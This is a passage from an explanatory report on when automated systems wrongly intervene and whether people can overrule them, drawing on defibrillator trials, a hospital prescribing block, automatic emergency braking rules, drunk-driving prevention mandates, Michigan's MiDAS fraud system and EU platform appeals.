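| Patients who had inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients who had appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

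"Inappropriate therapy" is a wrongful intervention: pacing or a shock for something other than a ventricular arrhythmia. Both new settings cut it by at least three-quarters. The high-rate setting also reduced the risk of death by an estimated 55%, with a plausible range of 15% to 76%. The delayed setting's 44% reduction in the risk of death could be due to chance.

More surprisingly, far fewer patients with the new settings received appropriate therapy, meaning treatment for real ventricular arrhythmias, yet deaths did not increase. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the results, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial* (2012), took this to mean that many slower tachycardias stop without treatment. Under the conventional setting, devices had often identified the rhythm correctly but treated it unnecessarily. These treatments resemble the "advisory" activations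 in the Virginia Tech study, in which trucks braked for real vehicles before the driver needed to react. Nobody can tell from a single recording whether a treated arrhythmia would have stopped anyway, but comparing the groups suggests that many would have.

### Why might fewer treatments save lives?

The treatments themselves may do harm. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* discusses how shocks may injure heart muscle, and pacing sometimes speeds up an arrhythmia instead of ending it. In the MADIT-RIT trial, patients who had received inappropriate therapy had about 2.6 times the risk of death of those who had not.

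Patients who receive shocks die more often, but they may have been more likely to die anyway, because diseased hearts produce more fast rhythms. A pooled analysis of MADIT-RIT and four other trials supports this view. MDedge's *Underlying heart rhythm, not ICD shocks, drives mortality* reports that the main influence on who died was the underlying heart condition that leads to fast arrhythmias. That condition does not explain why more patients died with the conventional setting, because random assignment should have spread the sickest patients evenly across the groups.

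Still, the benefit looks too large for the treatments alone to explain. With the high-rate setting, about 16 fewer patients in every 100 received an inappropriate therapy, and 3.4 fewer died. If inappropriate therapy explained all of those deaths, it would have killed about one in five of the patients who were spared it. Even if the avoided appropriate therapies were equally harmful, the figure would be more than one in ten, and most of the avoided treatments were pacing, not shocks. With only 71 deaths in the trial, chance probably exaggerated the benefit. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating" and suggested that pacing might be partly to blame.

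The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) reports a later, larger trial that tested pacing directly. Researchers assigned 2,595 patients to devices that either tried one burst of pacing before a shock or gave only shocks. Pacing ended 54% of the ventricular tachycardias and sped up 3.7%. Over five years, 14.6% of the patients with pacing had at least one shock, compared with 19.4% of the others, but the total number of shocks was not significantly lower. Patients with pacing also had more than twice as many arrhythmia storms, in which dangerous rhythms keep returning. Among patients with pacing, 15.1% died, compared with 13.5% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

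These results make it unlikely that pacing alone doubled the deaths in MADIT-RIT. They also suggest that a milder intervention can delay the harsher one and still create its own dangers, which complicates the case for having a car brake gently first.

Research on other ways of preventing shocks has been less encouraging. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock prevention does not reduce mortality* (2012) pooled 17 randomized trials with 5,875 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Those trials included drugs, whose side effects may have offset some of the benefit. *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) covered only device settings. It combined MADIT-RIT with three other randomized trials and two further studies, and found a large, consistent fall in deaths with no apparent increase in fainting. It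 is therefore reasonable to believe that less sensitive settings save lives, though the reason is uncertain.

### Current guidance and its critics

In an editorial published with the MADIT-RIT trial, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff urged doctors to program devices to delay treatment until an arrhythmia was certain. He accepted that this would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" in return for better overall survival, according to Stuart's *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial.

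International heart-rhythm societies adopted this approach in 2015, recommending high rate limits, long waits, and software that identifies rhythms from the upper chambers for patients like those in MADIT-RIT. After reports of patients harmed under the recommended settings, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues revised the advice for each manufacturer's devices in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (2020). They kept the general approach, arguing that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. They noted that patients never learn when they have avoided a needless shock, whereas the device records its failure to treat a deadly rhythm in detail.

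*Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (2017) describes ten patients whose working devices did not treat fibrillation in time, five of whom died. It also notes that the recommended rate limit, 185 to 200 beats a minute, was higher than researchers had tested on some manufacturers' devices. Devices sense and count heartbeats differently, so a limit that is safe in one may not be safe in another.

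*When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review led from Barts Heart Centre in London, argues that failures to shock are more common than they appear because hospitals rarely check the device after a death. Barts had found no missed arrhythmias in a review of 849 patients. But when its staff later examined data from 21 patients who had died, six had received no shock during a dangerous rhythm. Those 21 are a small and unrepresentative sample from a clinic with more than 4,000 ICD patients, and a dangerous rhythm can also result from dying of something else.

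According to the review, most accuracy tests of software that distinguishes harmless rhythms from dangerous ones use recordings from patients who survived, so they almost never include the software's fatal mistakes. MADIT-RIT avoids this problem because it counted deaths from every cause, including any from a missed arrhythmia, whether or not anyone examined the device. However, the trial can't establish the safety of higher limits or of devices it did not test.

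More recent evidence is consistent with the guidance but weaker. *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) compared two matched groups of 63 patients at a Japanese hospital, one with the recommended settings and one without. Seven patients in the first group received pacing or shocks, compared with 21 in the second. Three in the first group died, compared with ten in the second, but this difference was not statistically significant, and better heart drugs were also becoming common when the hospital introduced the new settings. In one patient, a drug slowed a dangerous tachycardia to below the device's limit for treatment, so the device did not treat it.

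According to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, about 7% of patients whose defibrillators use modern settings still receive a wrongful shock within four years. The paper proposes letting patients who remain conscious confirm or refuse treatment through a phone app.

### A computer block on two drugs

A trial in Philadelphia tested what happens when hospital software cancels a doctor's order. Warfarin prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, and the risk is much higher if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania were already phoning doctors who ordered both drugs, but some doctors still prescribed them together.

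In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011), Strom and Schinnar describe how they and their colleagues tested ordering software that refused the second drug, with results published in *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. The block was a nearly "hard stop", which a doctor could get past by phoning the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* defines a hard stop as one that prevents the user from continuing, at least without a significant step such as consulting an expert. A soft stop usually only requires the user to acknowledge the warning.

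In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to the block or to the usual phone call. They counted the block as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 blocked orders (57%) and 20 of 148 comparable orders in the control group (13.5%).

Strom and Schinnar report an 88% reduction in the odds of reordering. The share of orders that clinicians tried again fell by half, from 86.5% to 43%. The block worked best in the first three months and steadily less well after that.

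It also delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders it stopped. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because of these delays. The board had at first been so confident in the block that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. The block put four people in danger, but their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Strom's statement that the block "actually hurt people", reported in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, therefore overstates what the records show.

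The board had good reason to protect the next patient, but the trial could not show whether the block did more harm than good, because it compared prescribing in the two groups and not the total harm to patients. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many had bled. They also report treatment delays only for the group with the block.

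Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*. His example of a justified hard stop was blocking a pregnant woman's prescription for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. The threshold formula supports that distinction, since wrongly blocking an acne treatment does little harm, whereas wrongly blocking an urgently needed antibiotic could be fatal.

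### How often do doctors bypass softer alerts?

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review, still cites the Philadelphia trial as a warning, though it concludes that alerts that interrupt the doctor are probably more effective than those that don't. It also cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

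Many alerts are irrelevant, so these rates do not show that clinicians are careless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital made the alerts more selective, their number fell by 75% and clinicians accepted them more readily.

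The share of overrides that were right can also be misleading. Suppose that 92 of every 100 alerts are insignificant and that clinicians override 87, the median rate for drug-interaction alerts in the same review. If they dismissed all eight significant alerts, 79 of the 87 overrides, or 91%, would still have been right, even though the software prevented no harm. Evaluators therefore also need to know how many of the significant alerts clinicians acted on.

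More selective alerts seem to do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down more slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care, 57% in rheumatology, and 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Some of those clinicians may have known that the patient tolerated the drug, and others may have been renewing a prescription out of habit, but the counts alone can't distinguish the two.

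### What a control group can measure

In most of the road studies, researchers tried to classify each activation as justified or false. MADIT-RIT's main result on deaths did not depend on such judgments. Its totals include any deaths caused by wrongful treatment, missed arrhythmias, or treatment of arrhythmias that would have stopped by themselves. The IIHS comparison of trucks also counted all crashes, but trucking companies had chosen which trucks to equip. The study compared trucks with and without automatic brakes, so it could not show whether a higher or lower braking threshold would have been better.

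A carmaker could run a closer equivalent of MADIT-RIT by randomly assigning cars to one of two versions of its braking software. The trial would need many more participants, because crashes are much rarer than deaths among heart patients. Reliably detecting a 10% difference would require about 1,500 crashes in each group. At the trucks' rate of about one crash per million miles, a million cars would take about three months to reach that total. The researchers would also have to find crashes among the vehicles behind, which the cars' own data might miss.

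MADIT-RIT does not show that cars should brake less readily. An ICD can sometimes wait a minute to see whether an arrhythmia stops, whereas a car at 100 km/h travels about 70 meters in 2.5 seconds. A driver who reacts in time is the closest equivalent to an arrhythmia that stops by itself, but a driver who has fallen asleep will not react. The simulations by Olleja and colleagues showed that waiting for such a driver allows more crashes. Adding up the deaths from both kinds of error is also easier to justify in medicine, because both affect the same patient.

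The block tested in the Philadelphia trial is closer to other software that blocks people, but the conditions were unusually favorable. It covered a single, well-understood drug combination, and the users were trained clinicians who could phone a pharmacist. Even so, two patients waited three days for their medicine.

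## Should a person be able to overrule the machine?

A person can overrule a machine by canceling its action or by switching it off beforehand. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver usually cancels by pressing the accelerator while the car is braking, and switches the system off by changing a setting. Regulators have been more willing to allow canceling than switching off.

### The case for each side

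The best argument for letting a person overrule the machine is that machines misjudge unusual situations that a human understands at once. Carmakers and suppliers gave NHTSA many examples while it was writing FMVSS 127. Mitsubishi and SEMA, a trade group for makers of car accessories, warned that automatic braking could jackknife a vehicle towing a trailer that has no brakes of its own. Suppliers noted that some cars repeatedly brake for the same harmless structure. In later petitions to NHTSA, carmakers added parades, cycling races, and a kayak on the roof, which the software may not recognize when its front end hangs over the windshield.

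People are also supposed to be held responsible only for what they can control. A driver who is blamed for a crash but could not stop the wrongful intervention is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The Automotive Safety Council argued similarly that drivers should be able to turn AEB off, because it is an "assist function" and they are responsible for driving. NHTSA rejected both the description and the conclusion. Matching responsibility to control does not require an off-switch, because the law could instead make the manufacturer liable for whatever the driver cannot control.

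The argument against letting a person overrule the machine is that it exists for moments when the person errs. A driver who has not seen a pedestrian cannot judge whether the car should brake. An off-switch is worse still, because a driver who uses it to stop false alarms may have no protection days later. Other people also bear the risk, especially pedestrians, who have no say in whether a driver turns the system off. Several cities and an ambulance service supported NHTSA's proposal to prevent drivers from doing so.

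The threshold formula helps show when each side is right. Suppose again that a missed intervention does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Canceling a warranted intervention turns it into a miss, so drivers must cancel at least 100 wrongful interventions for every warranted one to break even. If only 1 activation in 100 is justified, a driver who canceled at random would nearly break even, and any better judgment would make canceling worthwhile. A more accurate system is harder for a person to improve on. In the Virginia Tech study, 60% of Company B's activations were real emergencies, so a driver who canceled every unneeded activation would still have to cancel fewer than 1 in 150 of the warranted ones to do more good than harm.

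### How vehicle rules divide authority

| Rule | Canceling an action under way | Switching off in advance |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 152 (AEB) | Makers must provide a way | Optional, but takes two deliberate actions at no more than 10 km/h, and the system comes back on at the next start |
| FMVSS 127 (AEB) | The ban on off-switches does not cover it | No dedicated switch, except for police |
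| EU speed assistance | The driver can exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator | Allowed until the next start |
| UN Regulation No. 175 (accelerator errors) | In the tests, pressing the accelerator fully must not defeat the system | Allowed under set conditions, with a display to the driver |

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined but the United States has not, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Taken strictly, that might have outlawed automatic braking, so an amendment that took effect in 2016 allows such systems if they meet international technical regulations for vehicles or, failing that, if the driver can overrule them or switch them off. The convention therefore leaves room for a UN regulation that removes the driver's final authority.

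The original text of the UN's regulation on AEB, Regulation No. 152, lets a driver interrupt the braking by any "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the turn signal. The United Nations also wrote that false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a Chinese standard published in July 2026 takes a similar approach to cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Under the standard, if nobody takes over and the car makes an emergency stop, it must not prevent the person from intervening.

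FMVSS 127 bans any control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. NHTSA made an exception for police, who sometimes need to hit a suspect's car or drive in tight formation. It also allows controls that turn AEB off as a side effect, such as a towing mode or the low-range four-wheel drive used off road. The agency expects cars to detect a trailer or snowplow, turn AEB off automatically, and alert the driver with a warning light.

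Many cars have a switch for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, and under these exceptions makers may let that switch turn off AEB too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that a driver determined to disable AEB might then give up both protections. NHTSA replied that makers can choose not to link the two, and that AEB must normally come back on at the next start. That limits the harm, but such a driver would still be safer with a switch for AEB alone. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) reports a 2026 proposal for UN rules to require at least two deliberate actions wherever turning off stability control also turns off AEB.

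The delay that NHTSA proposed in November 2026 would also postpone the ban, so large carmakers could keep fitting off-switches until September 2031.

### Speed assistance in Europe

The European Union has required speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system works out the speed limit from road signs or digital maps and warns a driver who exceeds it. Some cars also push back against the driver's foot or reduce engine power. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) presents the lack of such a requirement as one of the main complaints about NHTSA's proposal.

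Under EU law, the system must not stop drivers from exceeding the limit. If the camera reads a sign meant for a side road, the driver can press the accelerator a little harder and carry on. But a driver who is speeding on purpose can do the same, so the system mainly helps people who have not noticed their speed. Lawmakers accepted that it would often fail to slow speeding drivers in return for making its wrongful interventions nearly harmless.

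### When pressing the accelerator is the mistake

If drivers can cancel with the accelerator, some will do so by accident because they press it when they want the brake. The harder they try to stop, the faster the car goes. Older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to make this mistake, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. Japan proposed an international standard to prevent it, which became UN Regulation No. 175. The United Nations lists the regulation as in force since June 2025.

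*ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, a summary from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the test for systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal. The car stands 1 or 1.5 meters from an obstacle, and the tester fully presses the accelerator. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would without the system. Japan will require new automatic car models to pass from September 2028, and imports a year later. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* sets out a stricter version, which adds pedestrians, light trucks and cars that are already creeping forward, and applies to new models from September 2030. Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029* reports that South Korea has proposed a similar requirement for passenger cars from January 2029.

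The case for letting the machine overrule the driver is unusually strong when the driver floors the accelerator with a wall just ahead. A car accelerating from a standstill at 4 m/s² covers 1.5 meters in about 0.9 seconds, too little time for most people to realize they have the wrong pedal. Drivers also have few good reasons to do this on purpose, and a wrongful intervention leaves the car standing still or moving slowly. A driver trapped on a railroad crossing behind a lowered barrier would be an exception.

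Under UN Regulation No. 152, flooring the accelerator can show that the driver is aware of the danger, while under No. 175 it is probably a mistake. Both can be right, because No. 152 mostly concerns cars in motion and No. 175 mostly concerns cars that are stationary or barely moving. But a driver may also press the wrong pedal at speed, or press the right one without paying attention, as George McGee did in the *Benavides* crash.

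France raised the problem at a UN meeting in September 2025, citing a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports of false activations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the carmakers' international association replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator. It also noted that the car in Paris had been going 140 km/h and questioned whether the regulation was the main cause. In January 2026 the UN working party approved a group to revise Regulation No. 152 (GlobalAutoRegs, *AEBS*, 2026). The group will find it difficult to address both complaints at once, because making braking easier to cancel helps with false activations but also makes it easier for a confused driver to cancel necessary braking.

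### Cars that refuse to move for drunk drivers

The hardest case is a car that prevents drunk driving. If it had an override, drunk drivers could use it too, and the system would lose most of its purpose. Without one, a sober driver whom the car misjudges can't drive away.

In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require impaired driving prevention technology in new passenger vehicles. The law, as quoted in NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), says the technology must passively monitor the driver's performance, passively measure whether blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects impairment, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation." NHTSA takes "passively" to mean that nobody in the car has to do anything, unlike with the alcohol interlocks that courts order for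 convicted drunk drivers.

The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA missed that deadline, and in February 2026 it gave Congress no expected date for the rule. It said it had found no technology on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Researchers are developing breath and skin sensors, and cameras to detect signs of impairment in the driver's eyes and face. Some state governments are testing breath sensors in their own vehicles, but drivers have to direct their breath at these sensors.

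### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

NHTSA's main worry is the number of errors. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency warned that a system with 99.9% accuracy could still make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes. That estimate looks too low, since an error rate of 0.1% over 227 billion trips comes to 227 million errors a year, or about 620,000 a day. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect one of them to be wrongly blocked.

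Nearly all of these errors would affect sober drivers, because few trips involve drunk driving. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about 1 trip in 1,800. If the system made errors at the same rate for drunk and sober drivers, it would miss about 127,000 impaired trips, but 36% of its blocks would be justified. Interlocks for convicted drivers avoid much of this problem. If such a driver tried to start the car drunk once in every 50 attempts, 95% of the blocks would be justified at the same accuracy.

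Even 227 million wrongful blocks might be worth accepting. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the limit, about 30% of all US traffic deaths. NHTSA values the deaths that alcohol caused at $165 billion, or roughly $1,300 for each impaired trip. If the technology prevented nearly all of those trips, the benefit would exceed the cost of the wrongful blocks unless they averaged more than about $725 each, and most would make the driver late or require a taxi fare.

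The calculation is rough because it combines figures from different years, leaves out injuries, and assumes that a blocked driver does not find another car. The result also depends heavily on accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the system would wrongly block drivers about 2.3 billion times, and the break-even cost would fall to about $70. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to even 99.9%.

An average also hides the worst cases, such as blocking a parent from driving a child to the hospital or someone from escaping a wildfire. Even a correct alcohol reading could do harm in such emergencies, since a drunk person may be safer driving than staying. A simple emergency bypass would help these people, but any drunk driver could misuse it.

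A second test might work better. Suppose the car refused to move only if a separate test, wrong 1% of the time, also indicated that the driver was drunk. If the two tests made errors independently, wrongful blocks would fall from 227 million to about 2.3 million a year, while missed impaired trips would rise from about 127,000 to 1.4 million. That would still stop about 99% of drunk trips. However, real tests could share causes of error. NHTSA would also have to decide whether the law's requirement for passive detection allows a second test that the driver has to take.

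The law also allows the car to limit driving without preventing it, but NHTSA has not settled on how. Keeping a parked car from moving is fairly safe, but stopping a moving car in its lane could cause a crash, as a false activation of AEB can. Japan has chosen a milder approach for distracted and drowsy drivers. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require In-Car Systems That Detect Distracted, Drowsy Drivers*, the country plans to require monitoring systems in new models from 2031. These systems warn drivers with alarms and steering-wheel vibrations but leave them in control.

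### The "kill switch" dispute

The US requirement, as defined in the law, covers only technology that detects impairment and prevents or limits driving. Opponents call it a "kill switch," which suggests that the government could shut down a car remotely, but the definition does not mention remote control. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* disputes the claim that cars are about to get one. Without a rule from NHTSA, no carmaker has to install the technology in 2027.

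The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group, says the law does not authorize anyone to collect, store, sell or share driver data. MADD also rejects any technology that would give the government or police access to that data. But a law that doesn't authorize these uses doesn't necessarily forbid them, and NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it has to solve before it can propose a rule.

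Critics have a stronger point about errors. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) warned in October 2026 that the technology could strand sober drivers, and reported that NHTSA had still not issued regulations. Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* argues that Congress required technology that does not exist yet and is not the most cost-effective way to reduce impaired driving. NHTSA's findings agree with the first claim. The second depends on how accurate and expensive the technology turns out to be, which nobody knows.

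Congress has kept the requirement. On January 22, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 to reject Representative Thomas Massie's amendment to cut off funding for the requirement, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). Carmakers may adopt the technology before any rule exists, since IIHS plans to make features that address impaired driving part of its top safety award by 2030.

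### Do false alarms damage trust more than misses?

False alarms can also cause missed interventions if they make people ignore or disable a machine. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students, who did a tracking task on a screen while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Aids prone to false alarms hurt the students' overall performance more than aids prone to misses.

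The researchers distinguished two ways of depending on an aid. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both.

False alarms may do more damage than misses because they are more noticeable. Rice and McCarley examined this in *Effects of Response Bias and Judgment Framing on Operator Use of an Automated Aid in a Target Detection Task* (2011), where volunteers searched simulated baggage X-rays. The aid gave its verdicts as text messages, so that both errors were equally conspicuous. False alarms still did more damage, but the difference shrank when the researchers worded the messages neutrally rather than as explicit misjudgments.

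People at work may be more tolerant of false alerts. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analyzed 495 warnings of possible midair conflicts at US control centers, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding late. They had often seen the conflict coming and acted before the alert.

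Drivers' trust also depends on the reason for an alarm. In *The Influence of Distraction and Driving Context on Driver Response to Imperfect Collision Warning Systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) compared alarms that seemed random with alarms that were unnecessary but understandable because a real hazard was nearby. Only the random alarms reduced trust. This suggests that drivers will more readily forgive a car that brakes early for a real vehicle than one that brakes for a shadow, even though the early braking may slow the car more.

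None of this applies directly to AEB, which brakes whether or not the driver trusts it. Loss of trust matters mainly if drivers turn the system off.

### How many drivers switch systems off?

IIHS researchers checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for service and reported the results in *Observed activation status of lane departure warning and forward collision warning of Honda vehicles at dealership service centers* (Reagan and McCartt, 2016) and *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018). The table also includes the Cadillac study and figures that Volkswagen collected from more than 30,000 cars in Europe.

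| Vehicles | System | How often it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Hondas, 2016 | Forward-collision warning | 1 car in 184 |
| Hondas, 2016 | Lane-departure warning | About two-thirds of cars |
| Several makes, 2018 | Front crash prevention | 7% of cars |
| Several makes, 2018 | Lane-keeping systems | 49% of cars |
| Cadillacs, model year 2015 | Full automatic braking | 4% of driving time |
| Volkswagen's European data | AEB | Less than 0.005% of trips |

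Drivers seem to switch off systems that bother them often, even if each intervention is minor. A lane warning can sound many times on one journey, whereas AEB never brakes hard in error for many drivers. Even so, the US car dealers' association told NHTSA that only 59% of people in a Consumer Reports survey were satisfied with their AEB.

Volkswagen and the Alliance used the European data to ask NHTSA for an off-switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB), like the one Regulation No. 152 permits. In that data, drivers switched AEB off on roughly 600 of 12 million trips. Only 0.2% of the cars, or about 60, had AEB switched off more than ten times, and those cars could account for nearly all of the 600 trips. NHTSA refused, replying that roads and driving habits in the United States are different.

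The difference would have to be very large to matter much. The standard is expected to save 362 lives a year. If drivers turned off AEB on 0.005% of trips, and those trips were no more dangerous than others, it would save about one fewer life every 55 years. At the Cadillac rate of 4%, it would save about 14 fewer each year. But the design of the switch may explain more of the gap between those rates than nationality does, because under the UN rule AEB turns back on every time the driver starts the car.

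A resetting switch therefore looks like a better compromise than NHTSA's ban, though Volkswagen's data have limits. The company submitted them to support its own request, and the cars only had to meet the UN's easier collision tests. If stricter tests led to more mistaken braking, more drivers would switch AEB off. If carmakers had to report how often drivers did this, NHTSA could treat a sudden rise in one model as an early sign of false activations.

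### When is there time to overrule a machine?

A right to cancel helps little if the driver cannot use it in time. If a car traveling at 50 mph brakes in error at 8 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car will have lost 27 mph before the driver presses the accelerator. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², as in the milder Tesla complaints, it will have lost only 5 mph. The false activations in the Virginia Tech trucks were typically over before a driver could respond.

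Canceling is therefore most useful when the braking is gentle or lasts a long time. Even with hard braking, it can prevent the worst outcome, since the car in this example would take 2.8 seconds to stop. A driver who cancels after 1.5 seconds is still moving at 23 mph, which is safer in fast traffic than standing still.

The driver or pilot also has to know how to override the system. The truck driver on Interstate 285 pressed the correct pedal, but not nearly hard enough. Regulation No. 152 requires makers to list the actions that cancel braking, but the list goes to the technicians who test the car, even though drivers need it more. Lion Air's pilots had a switch that would have stopped MCAS, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

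Carmakers must also set a threshold for how hard a driver has to press to cancel automatic braking. If a light touch is enough, a startled driver may cancel braking that would have saved a pedestrian, but if it takes a heavy push, some drivers will fail to cancel braking that endangers them. Explaining the controls better won't remove this trade-off, because a driver who feels the car brake hard often can't tell at first whether it has detected something real.

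When people have only seconds to act, limits on the machine's power, like those on the redesigned MCAS, protect them more reliably than a control they must find and understand. By contrast, a sober driver wrongly prevented from starting a car has plenty of time and knows that the machine is wrong, but needs a second test or a person with the power to unlock the car.

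## Where do AI systems already block people, and how often wrongly?

Software already locks people out of benefits, online accounts and AI models, often with no second test and nobody available to undo a mistake. Governments and companies have published some error rates for these lockouts, but the rates aren't directly comparable because some cover only people who appealed, while others cover everyone the software checked.

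### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in unemployment claims. The agency had been under financial pressure, owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's Auditor General had found possible oversights in its work, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan.

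Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) covers accusations up to August 2015. A later press report in the AI Incident Database gives a total of about 40,000 people accused and an error rate as high as 93%. If that rate applied to everyone accused, about 37,000 people would have been wrongly accused. Either the 93% covers only some of the accusations, or 20,000 is a large undercount.

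The state auditor's review of February 2016 found that the accusation of fraud did not stand in 92% of appeals, a similar figure but with a different denominator. Innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so this rate would normally overstate the errors. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, which kept them from appealing in time, so the appeals leave out an unknown number of innocent people. Neither rate shows how much real fraud MiDAS caught or missed.

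The agency took money from people's paychecks and tax refunds, as the Michigan Attorney General (2022) acknowledged when announcing a settlement. A carmaker may pay when its brakes act wrongly, but Michigan had the opposite incentive because each accusation brought it repayments and fines, while the accused person bore the cost of a mistake. If a wrongful intervention costs the operator nothing, the threshold formula puts the operator's cheapest threshold at zero, so the operator would accuse anyone with any chance of being guilty.

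Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in 2015, arguing that it had violated their right to due process under the state constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let them seek damages from the state. The vote was 4–3, and the court had never before held that people could claim damages for such a violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The court also ruled that the state could not rely on governmental immunity, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

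Michigan compensated only some of the people its system had harmed, and it did so late. The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement covered only wrongly accused people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015. The lawyers' list had about 8,100 names, a fifth of the 40,000 accused, so the settlement averaged about $2,500 each before legal fees.

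### Appeals against online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to give people a remedy much sooner. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give specific reasons when it removes a post, suspends an account or stops paying a user, and must disclose any automation used in the decision. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept free complaints for at least six months after a decision, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automation alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body, although its decision does not bind the platform. These duties do not cover a bank whose fraud software closes a customer's account.

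Platforms reversed almost 50 million content moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026), so about 30% of those complaints succeeded.

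The share of all decisions that were wrong may differ from 30%, because most people may never complain and those who do may have better cases than the rest. The platforms were also judging their own work, so they probably upheld some wrongful decisions. The total includes removed posts and posts that the platform had made harder to find, so 30% is not the rate for account closures alone.

Figures for a single company have the same limits. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals between July and December 2025, or 42% of those it received. The share rises to 47% when duplicates are excluded. Automattic counts an appeal as approved if the company changed its decision, even if it did not fully reverse it.

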